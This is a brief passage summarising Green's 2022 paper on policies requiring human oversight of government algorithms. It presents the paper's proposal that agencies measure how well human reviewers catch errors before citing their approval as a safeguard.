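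*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it to justify using an algorithm. This would extend the logic of tool qualification to people. An organisation that cites human approval as a safeguard would have to measure what its reviewers catch, just as it would for an automated judge.
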